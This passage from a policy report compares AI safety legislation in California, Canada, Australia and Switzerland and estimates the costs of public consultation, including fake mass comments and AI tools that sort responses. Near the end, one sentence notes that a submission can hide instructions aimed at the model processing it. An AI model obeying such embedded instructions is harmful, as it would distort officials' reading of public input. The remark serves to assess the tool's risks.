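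The California Chamber of Commerce was grateful for the veto of SB 1047, arguing that the bill would have stifled innovation and put the state's position as a global hub at risk (CalChamber, 2024). Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto gave up the country's "most promising opportunity" for guardrails on AI development. The bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world in a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

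A bill's supporters can lose their mandate after a veto, but Newsom's statements made that less likely and made it hard for him to treat the subject as closed. He wrote that he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that on the same day he announced he had enlisted leading AI experts to help the state.

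### The working group consults

Newsom asked three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and a final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) names 24 people who reviewed the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, who was also a chair of the EU Code of Practice. The group also posted the draft online with a feedback form.

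The form drew over 60 submissions. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them, so the general public sent at most a quarter. The group had asked mainly for expert views. Its summary doesn't name any respondents, so outsiders can't check whether companies got more of what they wanted than campaigners did.

The final section of the report sets out the criticisms and the changes.

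| Part of the report | Criticism in the submissions | Change in the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The group's task was unclear, the description of AI was out of date, and California might clash with other jurisdictions | More on federal and foreign rules and on competitiveness, and new evidence of risks |
| Lessons from history | AI companies do more about safety voluntarily than tobacco and oil companies did, and the report neglected policy failures | More on incentives, on state and federal roles, and on AI that companies use internally |
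| Transparency | Disclosure needs a clear purpose, and whistleblower protection needs more discussion | Disclosure should be "purposeful". New references to free-speech challenges and to whistleblowers who are not employees |
| Incident reporting | Key terms lacked definitions, and reporting would be a burden | More emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, and a mention of reporting fatigue |
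| Which developers to cover | Thresholds must adapt. Respondents disagreed about using computing power | Stronger criticism of relying on computing power alone |

Bommasani and colleagues attribute the changes to "further review, feedback, and the rapid pace of change", so the cause of any one change is uncertain. The new wording on purposeful transparency closely matches what respondents asked for. But Bommasani and colleagues would probably have added the new evidence of risks even if no one had commented, because some of it came from models that companies released after the draft.

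Some respondents had called computing thresholds useful and necessary, but the group moved in the opposite direction. Others wanted the report to cover schools, jobs or public funding for research. The group recorded those requests but treated them as outside its task. It also said that it still disagreed with many of the criticisms it had summarised. This response is more useful than simply thanking respondents, because readers can at least see which arguments the group heard and rejected.

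### SB 53 grows, then shrinks

SB 53 began in 2025 as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener said the group's report showed policymakers "must act with haste", and in July he amended the bill to draw on it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed to strengthen the bill further. Its July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), recommended yearly outside audits from 2030 and a duty for developers to disclose whether they could shut their models down.

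By September, most of the changes went the other way. In a second analysis of the bill, also called *SB 53* (2025), the committee explained that the authors had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They had

- removed the audits
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue at which the heavier duties begin from $100 million to $500 million
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
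- made companies' assessments of risks from internal use confidential instead of public
- replaced the attorney general's power to update the law's scope with yearly recommendations to the legislature.

In July, a risk counted as catastrophic if it threatened death or serious injury to more than 100 people. By September the threshold had dropped to 50, so the definition covered more risks.

Two of the working group's ideas appeared in the July bill but were later removed. The group had recommended outside evaluation of AI companies, which became an audit duty in July and was gone by September. After its consultation, the group had also added a reference to protecting whistleblowers who are not employees. The July bill protected contractors, but the final law does not. The consultation evidently influenced the report, which influenced the bill, but the bill's opponents had a later chance to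 change it.

The committee's explanation is unusually direct evidence that opposition changed the text, though it doesn't link each cut to a particular opponent. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended further. Anthropic supported it. The committee warned that some of these positions might be out of date because the latest amendments were about a week old.

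The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

### The two bills compared

The entries for SB 1047 come from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), and those for the new law come from GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Both sources reproduce the legal text.

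| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess each model before using or releasing it, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down models it controls | No duty |
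| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None, but must describe how it uses outside evaluators |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations, if a violation causes harm or imminent danger. Courts could also award damages | Up to $1 million per violation, whether or not it causes harm |
| Transparency | Publish a redacted framework and audit report | Publish the framework, reasons for major changes, and a report on each new model |
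| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Supervision | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator |

The most important loss was a standard set by the state. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 instead lets a large developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and the developer breaks the law if it ignores them. A company with a vague framework can comply easily, and all twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored well under 50%.

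The incident rules also differ in what developers must report, not only in how soon. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a powerful model within 72 hours if the theft increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had used the model yet. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to a model as an incident only if it results in death or injury, so the developer wouldn't have to tell the state about the theft until someone had already been harmed.

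The penalties in SB 1047 and SB 53 are harder to rank. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation, 50 times the limit under SB 53, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that merely fails to publish its framework. SB 53 also requires smaller companies that train a model above the computing threshold to report incidents, but its penalty section mentions only large developers.

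SB 53 improves on SB 1047 in some ways. A developer that makes a major change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also gives fairly strong protection to the whistleblowers it covers. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

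Supporters of SB 1047 seem to have accepted the narrower SB 53. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the working group and helping to refine the bill (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The group's three leaders said the law moved towards their principle of "trust but verify". The Assembly committee, however, called SB 53 "very light-touch" and "much narrower than its predecessor".

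### Did the second bill answer the veto?

SB 53 follows the expert report closely on transparency and incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended a system that requires developers to report incidents and allows others to do so, and the law sets up such a system. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also finds that the law adopts key elements of the report.

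Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 was that it focused on the largest models, but SB 53, which he signed after vetoing that bill, has the same computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because a fairly small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and potentially risky model. They allowed that a revenue threshold could make sense if the aim was to protect start-ups.

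The charitable explanation is that a law that mainly requires disclosure promises less safety than one that bans dangerous releases, so its gaps may be less misleading. The legislature also wrote into SB 53 that smaller developers might need regulating later. The less charitable explanation is that Newsom's real objection was to the burden on companies, which SB 53 reduced. The texts fit both explanations. In either case, a second bill that followed the veto message literally would have been very different from SB 53.

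### What the lost year cost California

California laws usually take effect on the January after the governor signs them, so most of SB 1047's duties would have begun in January 2025, a year before SB 53 took effect. SB 1047's audits and largest fines would have begun in January 2026, at the same time as SB 53, but because of the veto they never took effect.

AI systems became more capable in the meantime. Bommasani and colleagues found that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown in the three months between their draft and final reports. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Both companies had tested for these dangers without a state law requiring it, so SB 1047 would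 have made more difference to developers that tested less.

Federal policy also became a weaker substitute for the vetoed bill. In his veto message, Newsom had cited the US AI Safety Institute's work as one of several efforts that would inform policy. Four months later, President Trump rescinded the executive order behind much of the federal government's work on AI safety. In mid-2025, Congress considered barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. The ban might have prevented California from enforcing SB 53, though it could also have blocked SB 1047 had that bill become law.

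After the veto of SB 1047, California became the first state with a law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For someone who wanted strict rules, this was worse than approval of SB 1047 but better than what existed before. Someone who thought SB 1047 would drive developers away would say the veto improved the outcome. Nobody has measured how much safer either bill would make people.

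### Canada: a bill that never came to a vote

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have required organisations responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater. The act covered AI products and services in general and was not a safety framework for the most advanced models.

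The government introduced the act without a public consultation and left even the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics also objected that the minister who promoted the AI industry would oversee its regulation. The government replied that it had held more than 300 meetings about the larger bill since introducing it, but critics pointed out that most were with businesses. In late 2023, the minister proposed extensive amendments, including a list of high-impact uses and new duties for general-purpose AI. Dozens of civil society groups and experts still wanted him to withdraw the act and start again.

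A parliamentary committee was still working through the bill's privacy provisions when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025. He ended the parliamentary session the same day, so the bill lapsed.

Criticism of the consultation probably contributed to the act's delay but did not directly defeat it. If the government had consulted first, it might have introduced a text that didn't need rewriting, and Parliament might have passed it before the political crisis. But disputes over privacy also held up the bill, and a better AI section would not have settled those.

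The criticism may have had more effect afterwards. The government that won the April 2025 election could have introduced an improved version, but the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he wanted less emphasis on regulation. Few people were campaigning for the old text. The government then consulted more than 11,000 people on an AI strategy. It had not consulted the public before introducing the act, which included penalties. The June 2026 strategy did not promise a replacement for the act.

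Privacy, consumer and human rights laws still apply to AI in Canada, and federal departments must follow a directive when they automate decisions. Companies can sign a voluntary code on generative AI that dates from September 2023. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, studies risks but can't order companies to do anything. It is unclear how much protection Canadians lost when the act lapsed, because the government had not expected it to take effect before 2025 and never wrote the regulations that would have determined how strict it was.

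### Australia: a government changes its mind

On 5 September 2024, Australia's government followed its 2023 consultation with a firmer proposal of ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. They included risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. The government asked whether to put them into existing laws, a framework law or a single AI act. On the same day it published a voluntary standard with almost the same ten guardrails.

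People had four weeks to reply. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, an account of its submission, an Australian advocacy group complained that this was less than half the time the government had allowed in 2023 and left it no time to coordinate the views of a wider campaign, Australians for AI Safety. The group supported compulsory duties for developers of the most advanced models but warned that one set of guardrails for every developer and user would regulate some too much and others too little.

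The government was re-elected in May 2025 without having introduced a bill, but Ed Husic, the minister behind the proposal, lost his post. In August, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. In December, the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and regulators instead. It also funded an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million.

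Criticism of the consultation had no visible effect on this decision. The group that complained about the deadline wanted binding rules, while the case for dropping them was mainly economic. The short deadline did not save time, because the government took 14 months after the consultation closed to decide against the plan. More time might have let supporters organise a larger campaign, but there is little sign that the number of submissions determined the outcome.

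Australians still have general laws on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and online safety. Officials replaced the voluntary standard with simpler guidance in October 2025. The fallback for advanced AI is slightly better than in 2023 because the country now has an institute to study the risks, but developers are not legally required to follow the guidance. Publishing the voluntary standard early may have made the mandatory version easier to drop, since the government could say that companies already had advice.

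### Switzerland: the same question put twice

Swiss citizens can force a vote on a law that Parliament has passed if they collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days. They did this with a 2019 law on electronic identity, which lets people prove online who they are. The state would have confirmed each person's details, but private companies would have issued the identities. Opponents compared this to letting companies issue passports. On 7 March 2021, 64.4% of voters rejected the law.

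The campaign had concentrated on a single feature, so it was clear after the defeat what to change. Three days after the vote, members of all six groups in the lower house of Parliament filed identical motions for a state-run identity. The government then held a public discussion of the basic design before drafting anything, and consulted again on a full draft in 2022. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski recommend that American agencies follow the same order.

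Under the new law, the state issues the identity, which is free and voluntary, and the holder stores it on their own phone. The Social Democrats and Greens, who had opposed the first law, supported the second. Opponents again collected enough signatures for a vote, this time arguing mainly that the scheme could lead to surveillance and become compulsory in practice. On 28 September 2025, 50.4% of voters approved the law, a margin of about 21,000 out of 2.7 million votes.

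By the first campaign's standards, rejection improved the law. But the improvement took four and a half years, and support rose by only 15 percentage points even though the government had removed the main objection. The result was so close that a slightly worse campaign could have lost the vote. Switzerland could wait because people still had passports and identity cards, and relying on them did not become more dangerous in the meantime. An AI law that took as long to return might have to deal with systems that its original drafters had not imagined.

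### Why two proposals came back and two did not

The two proposals that were formally rejected came back, while the two that lapsed or were dropped did not. But a withdrawal can also be followed by stricter rules. OpenAI shelved its chatbot initiative in California before any vote, and the legislature passed a stricter law within months. These cases therefore don't establish that an open defeat is better than a quiet withdrawal because it forces opponents to give reasons.

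What followed may have depended more on whether someone with the power to propose a law still wanted one. Wiener remained in the state Senate, and the governor had promised to return to the subject. Every group in the Swiss lower house asked for a new identity law within days. In Canada and Australia, the ministers who had championed the rules had left their posts by mid-2025, and their successors had other priorities. If that is right, a proposer who fears rejection should consider both who would write the next draft and what the law would be if nobody did.

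Four cases can suggest this but not prove it. People remember these four because each proposal was prominent and left a public record. Officials and companies presumably abandon many drafts that outsiders never hear about, and those are probably less likely to have successors. Counting only the prominent cases would make rejection look less harmful than it is.

We also can't know what would have happened if SB 1047 had been adopted. Courts might have blocked parts of it, developers might have complied only on paper, or Congress might have overridden it. Laws can also be delayed after they pass. Colorado adopted an AI law in May 2024, four months before Newsom's veto, and its duties were due to begin in February 2026. In August 2025, the state's legislature postponed them to the end of June 2026, six months after California's replacement for SB 1047 took effect.

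## What consultation costs

Consulting on a framework costs the organiser money, takes participants' time and can delay the rules. Organisers seem to rarely publish what an AI consultation cost, so most of the usable figures come from other subjects, such as transport and climate policy.

### What the organiser pays

Analysing the written answers is often the largest cost of a consultation. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of a medium-sized British consultation, with about 15,000 responses and a million words, at £80,000 to £100,000, and says this analysis typically takes more than half of the budget. Elsewhere the evaluation counts each answer to a question as a response, so the figure probably means 15,000 answers from far fewer people. If so, the consultation costs £5 to £7 per answer, including about £3 for analysis.

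Other estimates are much lower. Government Business' *Transforming public consultation analysis* describes a consultation with 28,000 respondents and 13 open questions, for which seven staff would have needed four months and £203,000 to label the answers by hand. If everybody answered every question, that is only 56p per answer and, at 150 working hours a month, about 40 seconds of staff time. The article promotes software, so any bias would probably be towards overstating the cost of hand labelling. Much of the gap between the estimates may reflect how carefully people read the answers.

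Reading the responses is a minor expense in a small technical consultation. The open questions in DSIT's call for views on AI security received at most about 1,400 answers in total. At £3 each, these would have cost around £4,000 to analyse. DSIT probably spent much more on the risk assessment, the survey of 350 organisations and the contractor who wrote the implementation guide.

Panels cost far more per person because the organiser has to find people, pay them and look after them for hours or days. In 2025 the innovation charity Nesta held 18 workshops with 144 people on an AI tool for government. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) says participants received £70 for an online session of about three and a half hours, or £90 in person. If the two formats drew equal numbers, these payments came to £11,520. Nesta does not give a total that includes the recruitment agency,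 facilitators, venues and videos.

Longer assemblies show how much those other items can add. Climate Assembly UK, which met over six weekends in 2020, had a budget of about £520,000 for 108 members, or £4,800 each. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019, had a budget of about €5.4 million for 150 members, or €36,000 each. An AI panel would need similar recruitment and facilitation, so these budgets are a reasonable guide to its cost, though they vary widely.

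### What a vote costs

Campaigners pay much of the cost of a public vote. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign for its California ballot measure on chatbots and was still the campaign's only funder in April 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. The pledge would cover about $18 for each of the 546,651 signatures the measure needed, if none of the money went to persuading voters.

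Starting late would have made the signatures harder to collect. Klaus and colleagues note that California allows six months and that many other measures were competing for signatures. But OpenAI's Chris Lehane told KQED in January 2026 that collection would probably begin in February. The state recommended submitting signatures by 17 April for the usual check of a random sample, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. If the campaign had started on 1 February, it would have needed about 7,300 valid signatures a day to meet that date.

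A contested campaign can cost many times more than collecting the signatures. The 2020 campaign over Proposition 22, on whether drivers for companies such as Uber are employees, cost more than $200 million. The public also pays to run the election. California's 2021 special election on whether to remove Governor Newsom cost about $200 million, or roughly $9 per registered voter. Adding a question to an already scheduled election costs far less.

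### What participants pay

People who answer a call for comment are usually unpaid. In its survey on the first draft of its Code of Practice, the EU asked for up to three written answers on most measures and sub-measures. The European Commission told participants they could skip anything that didn't interest them. But each organisation could send only one set of answers, so its contact person had two weeks to combine the views of colleagues in up to four working groups.

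A developer with a legal team in Brussels could give each part of the draft to a specialist, while a charity with one policy officer had to decide which parts to leave out. Large companies may need several departments to approve a text, but they can move staff onto an urgent task. If each of the 354 submissions took 20 hours, which is a guess, the respondents' work was worth about £142,000 at Nesta's rate of £20 an hour.

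The survey form also limited how much people could write. Answers on transparency and copyright could be up to 2,000 characters long, but those on systemic risk, the most technical part, were limited to 500, or about 80 words. Such limits save work for both respondents and officials, and partly address Wagner's worry that well-funded groups overwhelm officials with documents. But respondents could also upload supporting documents, which helped those who had staff to write them.

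*Mandatory Guardrails* came from a group that had four weeks to respond to Australia's 2024 consultation. The group could not coordinate its wider campaign's views in that time, but it still attached a detailed comparison of European and Canadian rules to its submission. A short deadline may therefore hinder agreement among many people more than it hinders expert analysis, and it favours organisations that already have settled positions.

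People first have to find out that a consultation exists. Nesta found that few of its participants knew much about public consultations, and one worried that "only the savvy people would know" about them.

### The price of delay

The delay from consultation is the time between the date a rule would have taken effect without it and the date it did take effect. Weeks when officials would have been waiting for something else anyway don't count. Delay allows harm that the rule would have prevented, and nobody has measured that harm for an AI safety framework.

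It is easier to compare a delay with the pace of AI. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every d months, then after a delay of t months they can complete tasks 2^(t/d) times as long. The table uses assumed doubling times of four and seven months.

| Period | Length | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment window on the EU Code's first draft | 2 weeks | 1.08 times | 1.05 times |
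| DSIT's call for views | 12 weeks | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Opening of DSIT's call to its response | 37 weeks | 4.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53 | 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| DSIT's draft code to the European standard | 20 months | 32 times | 7.2 times |

The tests and thresholds that drafters chose for the earlier model may no longer suit a new one that can complete tasks four times as long, though the new model is not necessarily four times as dangerous.

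The comment window is a small part of the time a consultation takes. Giving people two more weeks to comment on the EU's first draft would have barely changed how capable models were when the Code was finished. DSIT took twice as long to respond as it gave the public to comment, though the change of government may have slowed it down. An organiser could save more time by deciding faster than by shortening the comment window.

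Supporters of consultation can reply that a rushed text may need costly revision. Suppose, using invented figures, that each month of delay costs £1 million, a consultation takes three months, and correcting a bad rule later would cost £20 million, including what companies spent complying with the first version. The consultation then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of needing that correction by at least 15 percentage points. Consultation is therefore worth more when a text is hard to change.

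DSIT could rewrite its voluntary code at any time, for example, but Californian legislators would have needed a two-thirds majority to amend the chatbot initiative. An organiser can partly avoid the dilemma by issuing provisional rules and consulting while they are in force, though companies then pay to follow rules that may soon change.

### False and mass-produced comments

A consultation costs more to run when officials can't trust the replies. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a $4.2 million campaign for repeal that produced over 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. A college student opposed to repeal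 had used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names.

The commission repealed the rules, but its chairman had proposed this before the comments arrived, so the fake ones probably did not change the outcome. They did make it much harder to learn what the public thought, and investigators took years to establish who had sent them.

AI makes it cheaper to word each fake comment differently, which removes the easiest way to spot fakes. In one suspected case, the agency that regulates air quality around Los Angeles received more than 20,000 comments opposing rules to phase out gas appliances, and its board rejected the rules 7 to 5 in June 2025. Canary Media reports that most items on the agency's agenda draw fewer than ten comments. A public affairs consultant with links to industry had hired a company called CiviClick to deliver the emailed comments.

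The agency contacted about 175 of the supposed senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment. The denials are a reason to investigate, but five replies are too few to estimate what share of 20,000 emails were false. The agency also did not establish that AI had written them. Government Technology reports that CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people and called it "grueling work at times".

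Small public bodies would find large volumes of automated comments hardest to handle. The Californian state senator Christopher Cabaldon described a town of under 10,000 people receiving 30,000 automated comments two days before a meeting, with three or four comments from real residents mixed in (CalMatters has the transcript). At 19 seconds each, the median time officials took to check an answer in one British trial, reading them all would take 158 hours, or two full working days for ten people.

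Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). As introduced, it excluded AI systems from the terms "person" and "member of the public" in the state's open meetings and public records laws, so that agencies could ignore comments from AI systems. It is hard to tell which comments those are, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) points out that AI also helps real people to write comments. This reduces the effort that, in Olson's account, keeps ordinary people from taking part. But once commenting takes no effort, a large number of comments no longer shows that many people care.

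Stricter checks also discourage participation. If an agency demands proof of identity, some honest people will stay away, probably starting with those who fear for their privacy or their job. One planner suggested to Planning Magazine asking only for a postcode, which puts off fewer people but is easy to fake. For a technical framework, officials could spend less on identity checks if they judged each comment by its argument, since a correct point about a test is equally useful whoever sends it. They would still need to know who was writing when a comment reported a company's costs or claimed to speak for thousands.

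### Sorting responses with AI

The UK government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to reduce the work of reading consultation responses. It proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every answer. In a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

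The UK government estimates that such tools could save 75,000 days of analysis a year, which cost £20 million in staff time. An earlier government announcement put the number of consultations at 500 a year, so the average saving would be 150 days and £40,000 per consultation. At the same rate of £267 a day, the 22 hours of checking in the water review cost about £800, more than three times the cost of the AI.

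The wider savings are less certain. Nesta quotes an estimate of £80 million for the yearly cost of all government consultations. If both figures are right, analysis takes a quarter of the money, whereas the Department for Transport says it takes more than half. The department expects its own tool to save 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, or £1.5 million to £4 million a year across its 55 consultations. It estimates that the tool has already saved £0.5 million compared with having people carefully read every response, but acknowledges that officials sometimes read only a sample when there are very many responses. Highways Magazine adds that these are "opportunity cost" savings, meaning that staff can do other work but the budget does not shrink.

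Tests of accuracy mostly use the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is the share of the tool's themes that the human reviewer accepts, and R is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool assigns. If the tool assigns themes A and B and the reviewer thinks A, B and C apply, P is 1, R is 2/3 and the score is 0.8.

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a trial of the tool Consult on a consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed more than 87,000 answers. Consult scored 0.816 when compared with a single reviewer, and pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 when compared with each other. The Incubator concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process.

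The comparison is biased toward Consult because every reviewer saw its themes before deciding whether to change them. Suppose Consult labels 100 answers and two reviewers each correct a different 27. Each reviewer agrees with Consult on 73 answers, but the two agree with each other on only 46. Consult would look more reliable than either reviewer even if all 54 corrections were right. In the trial, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers and chose the same themes as each other 65% of the time.

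The trial also covered answers sent through a campaign website. Two people reviewed each answer, and Consult scored only 0.42 and 0.46 against them, while they scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round with one reviewer, Consult's score rose to 0.86. The Incubator found this encouraging, but such a large rise suggests that the score depends heavily on who checks the answers and how.

The Department for Transport ran a fairer test, in which people analysed the responses without seeing the tool's output. Its tool scored 0.75, compared with 0.93 when reviewers had seen its output first. Where the department could compare them, the tool generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the tool can count common themes, but when it had to find the themes itself, it missed about a quarter of those that people had found.

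For a safety framework, missing a theme matters more than miscounting one, because the comments that change a technical text are often unusual. A single respondent could have spotted DSIT's misuse of "data controller". The transport department's tool is designed to list rare points separately, and the officials who edit the themes can add others. In the water review, staff also read the responses from "stakeholders" in detail. This is a sensible precaution, but it may mean that staff read organised groups' responses and leave most individuals' responses to the tool.

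After discussing Consult, 67% of Nesta's 144 participants agreed that it would benefit the consultation process, and 45% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, while 29% thought the opposite. Many doubted that it would interpret sarcasm or regional slang correctly, and 85% chose human oversight as one of their three most important safeguards. More than three-quarters remained concerned about manipulation even after hearing how the developers planned to prevent it. Their concern was reasonable, since a submission can contain hidden instructions to the model that processes it. The developers had helped check the briefing videos for accuracy and balance, which may have made opinions slightly more favourable.

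### A worked comparison

Comparing the costs of a call for comment, a panel and a vote requires some strong assumptions. The assumptions here are that participants' time is worth £20 an hour, the rate implied by Nesta's payments, and that £1 is worth $1.30.

- **Call for comment.** The organiser spends £90,000, the middle of the Department for Transport's range, and receives 15,000 answers. If each person answers ten questions, there are 1,500 respondents, and each is assumed to spend three hours. Three changes result, as many as this account has traced to DSIT's call with some confidence.
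- **Panel.** It has 36 members, like the two juries on explaining AI decisions combined, and costs as much per member as Climate Assembly UK. That is probably too much for a shorter event. Payments cover the members' time. One change results, since the juries had one main finding that appeared in the guidance.
- **Vote.** A campaign spends the $10 million that OpenAI pledged and qualifies for a scheduled Californian ballot. Of 23 million voters, 60% take part and spend ten minutes each on the measure. It has a 35% chance of passing, the historical rate. The cost of printing and counting is left out.

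| | Call for comment | Panel | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 36 | 13.8 million |
| Spending by organiser or campaign | £90,000 | £173,000 | £7.7 million |
| Unpaid time | £90,000 | None | £46 million |
| Total cost per participant | £120 | £4,800 | £3.90 |
| Expected changes | 3 | 1 | 0.35 of a law |
| Total cost per adopted change | £60,000 | £173,000 | £153 million |

The vote costs the least per participant but by far the most per result, mainly because so many people each spend a little time on it. But it produces a whole law that binds companies, while the call might only correct a term in a voluntary code.

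Whether the call or the panel costs less per adopted change depends on the number of changes, which is the least reliable figure in the table. If the panel had led to three changes and the call to one, the panel would cost £58,000 per change and the call £180,000. With the table's number of changes, AI sorting that saved 50% to 70% of the organiser's costs would reduce the cost of the call to about £40,000 to £45,000 per change. Respondents would then bear at least two-thirds of the call's total cost.

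Delay could cost more than all of these sums. If a rule would prevent £1 million of harm a month, the 37 weeks between the opening of DSIT's call and its response would cost about £8.6 million, nearly 50 times the full cost of the call in the table. Responding one week sooner would save more than the organiser's budget.
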